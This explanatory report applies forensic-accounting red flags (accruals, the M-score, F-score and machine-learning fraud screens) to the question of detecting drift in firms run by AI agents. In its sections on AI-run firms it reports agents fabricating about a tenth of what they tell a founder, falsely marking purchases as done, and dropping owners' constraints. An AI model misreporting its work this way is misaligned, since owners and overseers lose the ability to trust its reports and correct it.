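# Corporate fraud warning signs as a model for detecting drift in AI-run firms

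## Why owners need warning signs, and what drift means in an AI-run firm

In forensic accounting, a red flag is an observable sign that is more common in firms that deceive their owners than in firms that do not. Examples include profits that never turn into cash and the abrupt departure of a finance chief. Auditors, regulators, investors and academics have collected these signs for decades, often by studying collapses such as those of Enron, an American energy trader, in 2001 and Wirecard, a German payments company, in 2020. Owners need the signs because they seldom see the company itself. They see accounts prepared by the same managers whose work the accounts measure.

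In 2025 and 2026, some entrepreneurs began letting AI agents run whole small businesses. These agents are programs that use language models to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The owners of these businesses also learn about them largely from reports, which the agents write. This resemblance raises the question of whether the accountants' warning signs would work there too.

### The principal-agent problem

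Economists know the owner's difficulty as the principal-agent problem. The classic statement comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. In their account a principal hires an agent to do something on the principal's behalf, and hands over some of the decisions along with the job. (The word "agent" here means anyone who acts for another, and is much older than the software.) If both sides look after their own interests, a manager will sometimes choose what suits the manager. The owner can spend money on watching, and the manager can spend money on guarantees of good conduct, which Jensen and Meckling call bonding. Some divergence usually survives both, and its cost to the owner is the residual loss. So

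agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss,

and in general nobody can bring the total down to zero.

Accounts and audits are meant to remedy this problem. Jensen and Meckling's theory is partly meant to explain why managers would voluntarily supply accounts and hire outside auditors to vouch for them. But shareholders still depend on what the manager writes down, even about matters the manager knows firsthand, such as whether a customer is likely to pay. *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies, warns that managers can often manipulate the records and override controls that otherwise appear to work. Audits reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. According to the same standard, auditors rarely authenticate documents, and a customer colluding with management may send them a false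 confirmation.

Jensen and Meckling also argue that the problem exists in every organization and at every level of management, so it could conceivably extend to AI agents. But their derivation starts from people who pursue their own interests, and it is not obvious that AI agents do.

### A sale that brings in no cash

Twelve investors own Alder Pumps, an invented company, and a hired manager runs it. In its first year Alder sells pumps for $900,000, collects all the money and pays out $800,000 in costs. Its earnings and its cash from operations are both $100,000.

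On 30 December the manager enters one more sale, for $200,000, to a customer who will never pay. The pumps stay in the warehouse, so the sale adds no cost. Under accounting rules, a company generally records a sale when it hands over the goods, even if the customer hasn't paid, so an unpaid sale looks ordinary in the books. Alder's earnings rise to $300,000, but its bank balance doesn't change. The unpaid $200,000 appears on the balance sheet as a receivable, which is money that customers owe.

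Accruals are the part of reported earnings not yet matched by cash:

accruals = earnings − cash from operations = $300,000 − $100,000 = $200,000.

Before the false sale, Alder's accruals were zero.

Accountants watch this number because covering up a false sale makes receivables grow, as the second year shows. If the manager admits that the receivable is worthless, writing it off cuts that year's earnings by $200,000. If the manager leaves it in place and wants to report $300,000 again from the same real trade, Alder needs another $200,000 of false sales, and its receivables reach $400,000 although it sells no more pumps than before.

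An honest company's books can look much the same. Suppose Alder had really delivered pumps to a hospital on 30 December, with payment due in 60 days. On 31 December the books would again show a large receivable and earnings well ahead of cash. The difference from a fake sale would appear only around the end of February, when the hospital paid. A company growing fast on credit terms may look like this every year, so high accruals are a red flag but don't prove fraud.

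### Error, misstatement, fraud and drift

Suppose Alder's bookkeeper makes an error and enters an invoice twice. No investor would care if the invoice was for $300. But if it was for $90,000, the year's reported earnings would be nearly double the true figure, and the accounts would contain a misstatement, which is a materially wrong figure or omission in financial reports. It still would not be fraud, because the bookkeeper did not intend to deceive anyone.

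Fraud requires a misrepresentation, materiality and intent to deceive. A misrepresentation is a false statement or a misleading omission. It is material if it is large enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. The PCAOB treats intent as the main difference between fraud and error. The 30 December sale meets all three requirements if the manager knew the customer would never pay.

That proviso is hard to apply. The auditing standard says that intent is difficult to determine, and auditors make no legal finding on it. The standard adds that fraud need not begin as a grand plan, since managers may tell themselves that a false figure is just an aggressive reading of complicated rules, or that it is temporary and they will correct it when business improves. People who study large numbers of fraud cases therefore count misstatements and allegations, and have to infer intent.

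Organizational drift is a lasting gap between what an organization does and what its principals direct it to do, whether or not anyone intends it. Unlike the other three terms, it concerns a firm's actions rather than its reports.

Drift can happen without deceit. Suppose Alder's owners have directed it to keep servicing its rural customers' old pumps. New installations pay better, so each month the manager moves a little more of the technicians' time to them, and each monthly report records the change accurately. After three years Alder no longer services any pumps, though nobody lied and perhaps nobody ever decided to stop. Jensen and Meckling warn against speaking of firms as persons with intentions, because a firm's behavior is more like a market's, the outcome of many separate dealings. This kind of drift fits their description well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls the slow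 version goal drift, in which goals that agreed at the start diverge as they change over time.

AI agents can drift too. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, an AI agent managing a San Francisco shop, told only to make it profitable, approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. In a more controlled setting, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents met business goals better than a single agent on the same model but followed their developer's behavior specification less closely, partly because sub-agents worked on narrow pieces of a task and dropped the overall constraints.

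Deceit can also happen without drift. Suppose Alder delivers a large order of pumps on 4 January and the manager dates it 30 December to collect a bonus. The pumps are real, the customer pays, and the company is doing the business its owners want. But the annual accounts are false, and if the order is large enough, the manager has committed fraud.

The distinction affects how much the accountants' signs could help an AI-run firm, because most of them point to false accounts, and the servicing example has none. The owners had every fact they needed but did not consider them together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar accumulation across society, where each handover of human judgment to AI agents can look reasonable and remain well controlled while people gradually lose power.

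An agent can only drift from a direction someone has set, and owners are also often vague about what they want. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform and when it should come back for consent. If the user never settled these questions, it is hard to say afterwards whether the agent drifted or made choices the user had left open.

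### How to measure a red flag

The PCAOB gives everyday examples of warning signs with innocent causes: an important contract may be missing because someone misfiled it, a ledger may fail to reconcile because of an honest mistake, and a ratio may jump because the economy changed. Owners can work out how much weight a sign deserves by counting cases, as in this hypothetical example of a test applied to 1,000 firms.

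| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Not misstating | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all firms that are misstating, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of misstating firms that the test flags, here 35 of 50, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of firms not misstating that the test flags, here 190 of 950, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged firms that are misstating, here only 35 of 225, or about 16%.

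People tend to confuse sensitivity with precision, which can differ greatly. This test catches most of the misstating firms, yet roughly five out of six of its alarms are false because honest firms are so much more numerous. If the base rate fell to 1% and the test stayed just as good, then out of 1,000 firms it would flag 7 of the 10 misstating ones and 198 of the other 990, and precision would drop to about 3%. An owner therefore has to know, or at least guess, the base rate to judge how much a flag means.

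The table's second row holds only firms that are not misstating. In actual studies, that row will also include some frauds that nobody has caught, because it is made up of firms *not known* to misstate.

### AI-run firms and the three premises

An AI-run firm is one in which AI agents make most operating decisions and produce most of the reports the principals read. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) sorts businesses into four types by degree of autonomy. In the first, the established type, people do everything. In the second, AI supports people's decisions. In the third, AI leads operations while people define objectives and intervene selectively. In the fourth, the autonomous business, people keep only high-level strategic oversight and governance. AI-run firms are of the fourth type or close to it.

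A few businesses are already close to being run by AI. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) gives an investor's account of a start-up that has a drug in animal testing and no employees. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue has grown 127.7% at one of the three businesses, while at another it is still 3% below its level at purchase. Skyfall AI says that a human owner still sets the direction.

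Such firms still have a principal. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out that even where shareholders unanimously abolish the board, ultimate authority stays with legal persons. The paper's harder case is a business whose ownership nobody can trace, such as one that a program set up without human direction, so there is no owner to warn.

The parallel between the two kinds of firm rests on three premises:

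1. Principals rely on reports.
2. Whoever writes the reports can shape them.
3. Shaping the reports leaves traces.

Owners may well rely more heavily on reports in an AI-run firm than in an ordinary one. Kolt stresses that AI agents operate at a speed and scale that cast doubt on conventional monitoring, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats how many AI agents one person can reliably oversee as an open question. There are also more layers between the owner and the work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses corporations run by AIs, expects the AI in charge to give broad permissions only to closely aligned systems and to pass small tasks to cheaper, partially aligned models. The owner would then read a report compiled from other reports.

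The second premise requires only that AI agents be able to shape a report, and there is little doubt that they can. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, the founder of a start-up staffed by AI agents said that about 10 percent of what they tell him is made up.

The parallel with fraud depends on whether drift also leaves traces. At Alder, the false sale left one because the manager controlled the ledger but not the bank, and no customer's money ever arrived. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an overloaded purchasing agent noted items as procured when they were not, and the missing goods were evidence of the error. In both cases, the evidence was outside the control of whoever made the false report. If AI agents keep the ledger, write to the customers and also reconcile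 the bank statements, less evidence is outside their control. However, an owner can keep every message the agents send, which is more than shareholders have ever had from human managers.

### Motive and known cases

The parallel may fail on motive. PCAOB lists three conditions that are generally present in a fraud: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way for those involved to rationalize the act. Opportunity carries over to AI agents. The other two describe people, and any red flag that works by spotting a reason to cheat depends on them. An AI agent has no salary or bonus to protect. Its false report might come from an eagerness to please, since *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that sycophancy can make AI agents reluctant to challenge a request, or from objectives the owner doesn't know about. It might also involve no motive at all. *A journalist created a startup run almost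 entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that at the start-up with the 10 percent problem, a fabrication stayed permanently in an agent's memory and the agent later recalled it as true. It would take experiments to find out whether an instruction to hit a target affects an AI agent the way a bonus affects a manager, and the answer may differ between models.

The other is a set of known cases. To calculate sensitivity, false-positive rate and precision, researchers need firms already sorted into those that misstated their accounts and those that, as far as anyone knows, did not. For ordinary companies, they can draw on decades of Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases (AAERs), the notices that the US Securities and Exchange Commission issues about accounting cases. These cover only misconduct that came to light and that the Commission chose to pursue, so a sign learned from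 them may partly indicate getting caught rather than misconduct itself. AI-run firms have no comparable record, only a few ventures and experiments, most of them very recent and many described by the people who set them up. Nobody can yet fill in even a rough version of the table above for these firms.

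## Scores computed from financial statements

Alder Pumps, the invented company from the previous section, had no accruals until its manager entered a false sale, so the sale stood out. Real companies always have some accruals. A growing wholesaler's customers owe it more every year, and a factory deducts depreciation, a charge for equipment wear that involves no payment. An outsider using accruals as a red flag therefore needs some idea of how large they should be.

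Accounting researchers have tried to estimate earnings manipulation from published accounts since the 1980s. The later M-score and F-score combine accruals with other ratios into one number for each company and year. An owner can compute either score from two or three years of accounts without visiting the company. But the manager prepares those accounts, which limits what any such score can find.

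### Predicting normal accruals

The Jones model, which dates from 1991, predicts what a company's accruals would be if nobody had tampered with them:

accruals = a + b × change in sales + c × property, plant and equipment + residual

Researchers divide every amount by the company's total assets a year earlier so that large and small companies are comparable. They usually estimate a, b and c from all the companies in the same industry and year. The formula includes sales because growing companies have more unpaid invoices, and equipment because depreciation lowers earnings but not cash. The residual is the part of accruals that these two ordinary causes don't explain. Researchers call it "discretionary accruals" and read a large positive residual as a sign that managers have inflated earnings.

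This model can partly miss a false sale. When Alder's manager invents a $200,000 sale, accruals rise, but so does the change in sales, which raises the accruals the formula predicts. The modified Jones model of 1995 subtracts the growth in receivables from the growth in sales, so that only sales customers have paid for raise the prediction. However, this makes all growth in unpaid sales suspect, including an honest December delivery to a hospital. Unusually good or bad years can also produce odd accruals for innocent reasons, so a further refinement, performance matching, subtracts the residual of another company in the same industry with a similar return on assets.

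*Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Dechow, Ge and colleagues, 2011) tested whether these refinements help. It took companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of overstating earnings and compared each one's misstated years with its other years. The t-statistic below is the average difference divided by its statistical noise, so a higher number means a clearer separation.

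| Measure | t-statistic |
| --- | --- |
| Change in receivables | 6.12 |
| Working-capital accruals | 4.43 |
| Broad accruals (including long-term items) | 3.85 |
| Modified Jones residual | 3.10 |
| Performance-matched residual | 2.55 |

All five measures were significantly higher in misstated years, so the residuals carry some information. But each round of adjustment made it harder to separate misstated years from others, and the crudest measure, growth in unpaid invoices, separated them best. The average gap was slightly larger for the modified Jones residual (6.3% of assets) than for working-capital accruals (5.3%), but the residual was much noisier, probably because estimating what is "normal" for a whole industry adds more error than it removes.

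Dechow and colleagues also suspect a more specific fault in the modified Jones model. It counts growth in cash sales as a normal cause of accruals, so it can treat part of the tampering as normal. The researchers had expected cash sales to fall in misstated years, but cash sales rose. Many managers had shipped next quarter's orders early or pushed goods onto real customers at the end of a quarter, and some of those customers paid.

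Jones, Krishnan and Melendrez (2007), whose first author is not the Jones of the Jones model, ran a similar comparison on 118 companies that the SEC had charged with fraud. Total accruals were associated with fraud, but the residuals from the Jones, modified Jones and performance-matched models were not. Depending on the model, between 27% and 39% of the fraud observations had negative residuals, although every company had overstated its income.

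The Dechow-Dichev model, a 2002 refinement, did better than plain accruals in both studies. It assumes that a genuine receivable soon turns into cash, so it compares working-capital accruals with cash flows in the previous, current and following years. Its residual had a t-statistic of 5.92 in the 2011 comparison. However, the calculation needs the following year's cash flow, so an owner gets the result a year late.

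Hindsight also improves the results for the other measures in the table, because the comparison includes the years after each misstatement, when false accruals reverse. When Dechow and colleagues compared misstated years with only the earlier years, accruals were no higher in the misstated years. They agree with Bayley and Taylor (2007), who concluded that researchers should stop refining residuals and use other ratios alongside plain accruals.

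### The M-score

Beneish (1999), in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, had already done this. He took companies that the SEC or the press had identified as manipulators, compared them with 2,332 others from the same industries and years, and fitted an index of eight ratios that became known as the M-score:

M = −4.840 + the sum of the eight ratios, each multiplied by its coefficient

Seven of the ratios are indexes that compare this year with last year, so a value of 1 means no change. The eighth, TATA, is accruals as a fraction of total assets. Some ratios are meant to detect distortion in the accounts, and others are meant to detect pressure that might tempt a manager to distort them. The table gives the coefficients and groups the ratios as in CFA Institute's *Detecting Earnings Manipulation and Fraud* (2013).

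| Ratio | Calculation | Coefficient | What a high value may mean | Captures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSRI | Receivables ÷ sales, this year over last | 0.920 | Sales that nobody has paid for | Distortion |
| GMI | Gross margin, last year over this | 0.528 | Shrinking markup on goods | Pressure |
| AQI | Share of assets that are neither current assets nor property, plant and equipment, this year over last | 0.404 | Running costs recorded as assets | Distortion |
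| SGI | Sales, this year over last | 0.892 | Growth that is hard to sustain | Pressure |
| DEPI | Depreciation rate, last year over this | 0.115 | Slower depreciation, which raises profit | Distortion |
| SGAI | Selling, general and administrative costs ÷ sales, this year over last | −0.172 | Falling efficiency | Pressure |
| TATA | Accruals ÷ total assets | 4.679 | Profit without cash behind it | Distortion |
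| LVGI | Current liabilities and long-term debt ÷ total assets, this year over last | −0.327 | Tighter constraints from lenders | Pressure |

Beneish built every ratio so that a higher value should mean more risk, but the coefficients for overheads and debt came out negative, so a rise in either slightly lowers the score. Neither is among the five ratios that Dechow and colleagues list as important in his results (receivables, gross margin, asset quality, sales growth and accruals). In practice, the formula therefore measures pressure mainly through growth and margins.

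In Beneish's probit model, the M-score is a position on the bell curve, and the share of the area under the curve to its left is the estimated probability of manipulation. A company scoring above −1.78, which corresponds to a probability of only 3.75%, counts as a likely manipulator. Beneish set the cut-off this low because missing a manipulator costs an investor about 20 times as much as avoiding an honest company. According to CFA Institute, he estimated that a manipulator's shares lose about 40% in the quarter of discovery, while an innocent company's shares earn about 2% in a quarter.

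Other writers use different cut-offs. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* uses −2.2, and a third of the 25,468 companies in that study scored above it. The choice of cut-off can determine whether a company is flagged. Carillion, a British construction company that collapsed in 2018, had an M-score of −2.113 for 2016, according to Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*. He counts it as a case the model missed, but a cut-off of −2.2 would have flagged it.

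An invented company, Birch Valves, shows how the arithmetic works. Birch's real business is the same in both years, but in the second year its manager records a $200,000 sale to a customer who doesn't exist. Amounts are in thousands of dollars and exclude taxes and interest.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, true | Year 2, with false sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Cost of goods sold | 600 | 600 | 600 |
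| Selling, general and administrative costs | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Depreciation | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Earnings | 150 | 150 | 350 |
| Cash from operations | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Receivables | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Inventory | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Property, plant and equipment | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Other assets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total assets | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Current liabilities and long-term debt | 500 | 500 | 500 |

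With the true accounts, all seven indexes equal 1. Accruals are 150 − 200 = −50, or −0.05 of total assets, and the M-score is −2.71, well below the cut-off. The false sale changes the ratios as follows.

| Ratio | Value with false sale | Coefficient × value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DSRI | (300 ÷ 1,200) ÷ (100 ÷ 1,000) = 2.50 | 2.300 |
| GMI | 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.422 |
| AQI | (100 ÷ 1,200) ÷ (100 ÷ 1,000) = 0.83 | 0.337 |
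| SGI | 1,200 ÷ 1,000 = 1.20 | 1.070 |
| DEPI | 1.00 | 0.115 |
| SGAI | (200 ÷ 1,200) ÷ (200 ÷ 1,000) = 0.83 | −0.143 |
| TATA | (350 − 200) ÷ 1,200 = 0.125 | 0.585 |
| LVGI | (500 ÷ 1,200) ÷ (500 ÷ 1,000) = 0.83 | −0.273 |

The products add up to 4.41, and subtracting 4.84 gives an M-score of −0.43, which corresponds to a probability of about 33%. Nearly all of the increase comes from receivables and accruals. The change in the gross margin ratio lowers the score, because a sale without costs makes margins look better. If a manager under pressure from falling margins fakes enough sales, the ratio will no longer show the decline.

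Because the indexes divide one year's figure by another's, a very small figure last year can make this year's index very large. Satyam, an Indian outsourcing company that admitted in 2009 to inflating its profits for years, is one of Beneish's successes, with an M-score of 0.703 for 2007. Its asset quality index was 7.04 that year, up from 0.04 the year before. If that index had been 1, the neutral value, the M-score would have been about −1.74, barely above the threshold for flagging a company. For 2008, the last year before the confession, Satyam's actual M-score was −1.835, which was too low to flag it.

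Even so, the M-score has lasted. Beneish co-wrote a comparison of seven fraud models that found it the most economically viable for investors, according to the Kelley School of Business, where he teaches.

### The F-score

Dechow and colleagues started from a much larger set of cases, the 2,190 AAERs (the SEC's notices of accounting cases) that named a company between 1982 and 2005. Many notices concerned the same company (Enron had 24), and some alleged bribery or other misconduct unrelated to earnings. The researchers read them all and identified 676 companies that had misstated at least one quarterly or annual report. They excluded misstatements corrected before the year's end, years in which a company had understated its earnings, and companies without usable data. This left 494 misstating firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year) for Model 1, the simplest version of their score.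 The comparison group was 132,967 other firm-years.

Unlike Beneish, Dechow and colleagues did not match the misstating companies with similar ones. They wanted users to be able to compare any company's risk with the average, which required a sample with misstatements at roughly the rate at which the SEC finds them. They also avoided indexes. They started with a longer list of variables and dropped those that added little, leaving seven in Model 1. The table applies these seven to Enron's accounts for 2000, using the figures from their worked example.

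| Input | Calculation | Coefficient | Enron, 2000 | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accruals | Change in net operating assets other than cash ÷ average total assets | 0.790 | 0.01659 | 0.013 |
| Change in receivables | ÷ average total assets | 2.518 | 0.17641 | 0.444 |
| Change in inventory | ÷ average total assets | 1.191 | 0.00718 | 0.009 |
| Soft assets | Share of total assets that are neither cash nor property, plant and equipment | 1.979 | 0.79975 | 1.583 |
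| Change in cash sales | Percentage change in sales less growth in receivables | 0.171 | 1.33335 | 0.228 |
| Change in return on assets | This year's return less last year's | −0.932 | −0.01285 | 0.012 |
| Issuance | 1 if the company issued shares or debt, otherwise 0 | 1.029 | 1 | 1.029 |

The products add up to 3.318, and the model's constant is −7.893:

predicted value = −7.893 + 3.318 = −4.575

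A logistic function then turns the predicted value into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability = e^(−4.575) ÷ (1 + e^(−4.575)) = 0.0102

The final step divides this by the base rate in the sample, which is 494 ÷ 133,461 = 0.0037:

F-score = 0.0102 ÷ 0.0037 = 2.76

An F-score of 1 means average risk, so Enron's estimated risk was nearly three times the average. In absolute terms it was still only about 1%. (Nobody could have looked this number up in 2000, since the model appeared eleven years later.)

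Enron's score is high because four-fifths of its assets were soft, its receivables had jumped and it was raising money. Accruals, broadly defined, contributed almost nothing to the score. They were 1.7% of assets, close to the average for all companies.

Soft assets and issuance also affect the F-score most for companies in general. Dechow and colleagues moved each input from a typical low value to a typical high one while holding the rest at their averages. Soft assets changed the score by 0.595 and issuance by 0.559, while receivables changed it by only 0.099 and accruals by 0.077. Soft assets are things like receivables, inventory and goodwill, whose value depends on managers' estimates. A large share of them gives managers room to manipulate the accounts but is weak evidence that they have done so. More than 80% of companies issue some shares or debt in a given year, so the issuance input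 mostly marks the minority that don't as unusually safe.

Model 2 adds two measures from outside the main financial statements. The first is whether the company has operating leases, which at the time let it use assets without reporting the debt, and the second is growth in headcount minus growth in total assets. The idea is that a manager who inflates assets is unlikely to inflate the payroll to match, so headcount that lags behind assets is suspicious. Model 3 adds the company's stock return, relative to the market, in the current and previous years, because managers whose shares have risen sharply may feel strong pressure not to disappoint investors. Neither model put a larger share of the misstating firm-years into the riskiest fifth than Model 1 did.

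The headcount measure would be of little use for an AI-run firm, because a business without employees has no headcount to compare. Its computing bill may be a poor substitute, since agents can use a lot of computing power without producing anything.

### Where the scores break

Neither score suits banks. Dechow and colleagues left out banks and insurers because many of the accrual figures don't exist for them. A bank sells no goods, so it has no gross margin, and most of the money owed to it is from loans, which are its ordinary business. This excluded a considerable share, 12%, of the misstating companies they had found.

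Some manipulation does not show up in the ratios. WorldCom, an American telephone company, recorded ordinary running costs as property, plant and equipment. This raised its profit, but the asset quality index excludes these assets, and a cash flow statement treats such spending as investment, so earnings and cash from operations rise together. Beneish gives WorldCom's M-score for 2001 as −2.654, about what a company would score if nothing had changed from the previous year. The F-score should do better in principle, because its measure of accruals includes growth in long-term assets.

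Fast growth causes the opposite error, making the M-score flag honest accounts. A company with no accruals and no change in its other ratios exceeds the cut-off once its sales rise by about 79% in a year. Monthly revenue at one of Skyfall AI's businesses has grown by 127.7%. If annual sales grew by that much and nothing else changed, the M-score would be about −1.34, which is above the cut-off.

Growth is associated with misstatement, but the reason is unclear. Computer companies were 20.4% of the misstating companies in Dechow and colleagues' sample but only 11.1% of all companies. Managers in growing industries may be more tempted to cheat. Dechow and colleagues note that the SEC may also examine such industries more closely, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

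Acquisitions distort the scores even more. Suppose Birch's manager is honest, and at the start of the second year Birch buys a rival half its size with $700,000 of new shares. The rival has $50,000 of receivables, $100,000 of inventory and $250,000 of equipment. Birch records the remaining $300,000 of the price as goodwill, a soft asset. Its sales, costs and cash flow grow by half, so its margins stay the same.

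Suppose instead that there is no acquisition, and the manager who invented the $200,000 sale also forges a bank statement showing that the customer paid. Reported cash rises by $200,000 and receivables stay at $100,000. The table gives both scores for each version of Birch's second year, assuming Birch renews a long-term loan every year, which counts as issuance in the F-score.

| Birch's second year | M-score | F-score |
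| --- | --- | --- |
| True accounts, nothing changed | −2.71 | 0.62 |
| False sale, unpaid | −0.43 | 1.18 |
| False sale, with invented cash | −2.74 | 0.48 |
| True accounts after buying a rival | −1.56 | 1.45 |

The honest acquisition pushes the M-score past its cut-off and produces a higher F-score than the fraud does. That F-score would put Birch in the riskiest fifth of all companies, for which Dechow and colleagues found a threshold of about 1.4. Beneish warned in 1999 that a flag is only a reason to start an inquiry, because distortions in the figures may have structural causes rather than manipulation. In this case, an owner who knows about the purchase can quickly dismiss the flag.

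The invented cash is worse because it raises no flag to investigate. The forged accounts look slightly safer than the true ones on both scores. Researchers define both accruals and soft assets to exclude cash, assuming that cash is the one figure a manager can't easily make up. A forger who also invents the cash removes the gap that the scores measure.

Real forgers rarely keep all their figures consistent. In 2020, nobody could find the €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in trustee accounts. Beneish calculates an M-score of −1.161 for the company's 2017 accounts, well above the threshold for a flag. The receivables index was exactly 1.00, as it would be if invented cash had settled invented invoices. The high score came from 45% sales growth and from accruals worth 20% of total assets, which Beneish interprets as possible "asset bloating". Without those accruals, the M-score would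 have been about −2.1, below the threshold.

This is probably the scores' most important weakness for an AI-run firm, because the firm's agents may control both the ledger and the bank reconciliation. A wrong cash balance could enter the accounts without anyone forging a document. An owner can guard against this by getting the balance directly from the bank. At Birch, the bank would report $100,000 and the ledger would show $300,000, so the owner would know the cash balance was wrong without computing any score.

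## Machine learning screens and regulators' surveillance of filings

Researchers chose the ratios in the M-score and the F-score and used a computer only to calculate each ratio's weight. For a machine learning screen, researchers supply a long list of figures and a set of known frauds, and an algorithm searches for combinations of figures that separate the frauds from everything else. The algorithm can find patterns that a weighted sum can't express. For instance, growing receivables might be harmless at most companies but a bad sign at companies short of cash.

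An algorithm that can draw thousands of distinctions may end up recognizing particular fraudulent companies rather than fraud in general, a problem the best-known model in the field had. It will then do very well on any test that includes those companies again. A formula with seven inputs is less prone to this because it has little room to memorize individual companies.

### Boosted trees on raw accounts

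In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* (2020), Bao, Ke and colleagues gave their algorithm 28 raw figures for each company and year, such as cash, receivables, inventory, sales and the year-end share price. They had argued in an early draft, *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* (2015), that experts may have overlooked useful ratios and that reducing raw figures to a few ratios loses information. But the 28 figures all describe a single year, so the algorithm can't detect whether receivables have doubled. It can detect company size, and some of the patterns it finds may reflect which companies the SEC tends to pursue.

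The data cover 146,045 firm-years from 1991 to 2014. The SEC's Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases (AAERs) identify 964 of them as misstated, a base rate of about 0.7%. These labels are imperfect. According to *Prediction*, a textbook chapter that uses the same data, the only Enron-related release in the sample is an order against Citigroup for helping Enron make its accounts look better.

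The algorithm builds small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether receivables exceed $50 million and whether cash is below $5 million. One small tree is barely better than guessing, so a technique called boosting builds many in sequence. Each new tree is trained with more weight on the firm-years that earlier trees misclassified.

Suppose there are ten firm-years, each with a weight of 0.10, and the first tree misclassifies three. In the standard version of boosting, the weight of each misclassified firm-year rises to about 0.167 and the weight of each of the other seven falls to about 0.071. The three mistakes now carry half the total weight, so the next tree can't do well without getting some of them right. At the end all the trees vote, and the more accurate ones count for more:

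vote = ½ × ln((1 − error rate) ÷ error rate)

A tree that is wrong 30% of the time gets a vote of 0.42, and one that is wrong 10% of the time gets 1.10.

Fraud is so rare that a decision tree could classify every company as honest and be right 99.3% of the time. To prevent this, the algorithm trains each tree on all the known frauds and a small random sample of the other firm-years. In one version from the 2015 draft, the two groups are the same size.

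Bao and colleagues tested the model on later years than those it was trained on. They trained it on data from 1991 to 2001 to score companies' 2003 accounts. They repeated this for each year through 2008, always leaving a gap between the training and test years because frauds take time to surface. In each test year they flagged the highest-scoring 1% of companies, or about 60, because nobody has the staff to investigate thousands.

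Bao and colleagues reported that 16 of their model's roughly 355 flags were correct, a precision of 4.5%. A logistic regression on financial ratios, adapted from the work of Dechow and colleagues, found 9 frauds, with a precision of 2.63%. Bao and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.725. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen other firm-year, and guessing gives 0.5. They also used NDCG@k, which covers only the flagged 1% and gives more credit for frauds near the top of the list. Their model scored 0.049, 75% better than the ratio model.

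### Frauds on both sides of the test

Many frauds last for several years. If a company falsified its accounts from 2000 to 2004, the algorithm could train on its 2000 accounts and then recognize the same fraud in its 2003 accounts. To address this, Bao and colleagues relabeled a fraud's training years as honest whenever the same fraud also appeared in the test year.

Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that the remedy missed some cases. The program matched frauds by identification number, but 17 of the 413 fraud cases in the dataset had two numbers. One was Delphi, a company whose misstated years ran from 2000 to 2004. Its training and test years had different numbers, so the program treated the two sets of years as unrelated and left the training labels in place. Those 17 cases accounted for 10 of the 16 correct flags.

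Walker restored the original numbers and ran the authors' program again.

| Test year | Correct flags, as published | Correct flags, original numbers restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | 8 | 4 |
| 2004 | 4 | 3 |
| 2005 | 2 | 1 |
| 2006 | 1 | 0 |
| 2007 | 1 | 1 |
| 2008 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 9 |
| Precision | 4.5% | 2.5% |

The advantage over the ratio model had disappeared. (Rerunning the program without any change gave 15 correct flags rather than 16, for reasons Walker couldn't explain.)

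Bao and colleagues had told Walker by email that they gave a fraud a second number when missing data interrupted its run of years, but a gap in the data doesn't make it a different fraud. In *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* (2021), they maintained that their conclusions stood and argued that Walker should have readjusted the number of trees after changing the labels. Walker reported in *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (2021) that this adjustment produced one more correct flag, for a total of 10.

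In 2022, Bao et al. published an erratum acknowledging a "coding error". Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, compares the corrected results with the originals. After the correction, the machine learning model found 10 frauds and the ratio model found 8. The machine learning model's AUC barely changed, at 0.7228, and was still 7.7% higher than the ratio model's, but its NDCG@k fell to 0.0237, which was 13.2% lower than the ratio model's. The corrected model therefore ranks the whole population somewhat better than the ratio model, but it finds at most two more frauds on the short list that an investigator would use.

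The argument then moved to how the error arose. In *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article*, Walker objected that the error was in the dataset, not the code, and asked the journal to investigate possible misconduct. Gow also found it hard to see how anyone could make the error inadvertently. Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research’s Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, reports that the journal's reviewers did not consider misconduct definitively established and that the journal closed the case without publishing its report. Klein thinks the inquiry was inadequate, but he edits the journal that published Walker's critique.

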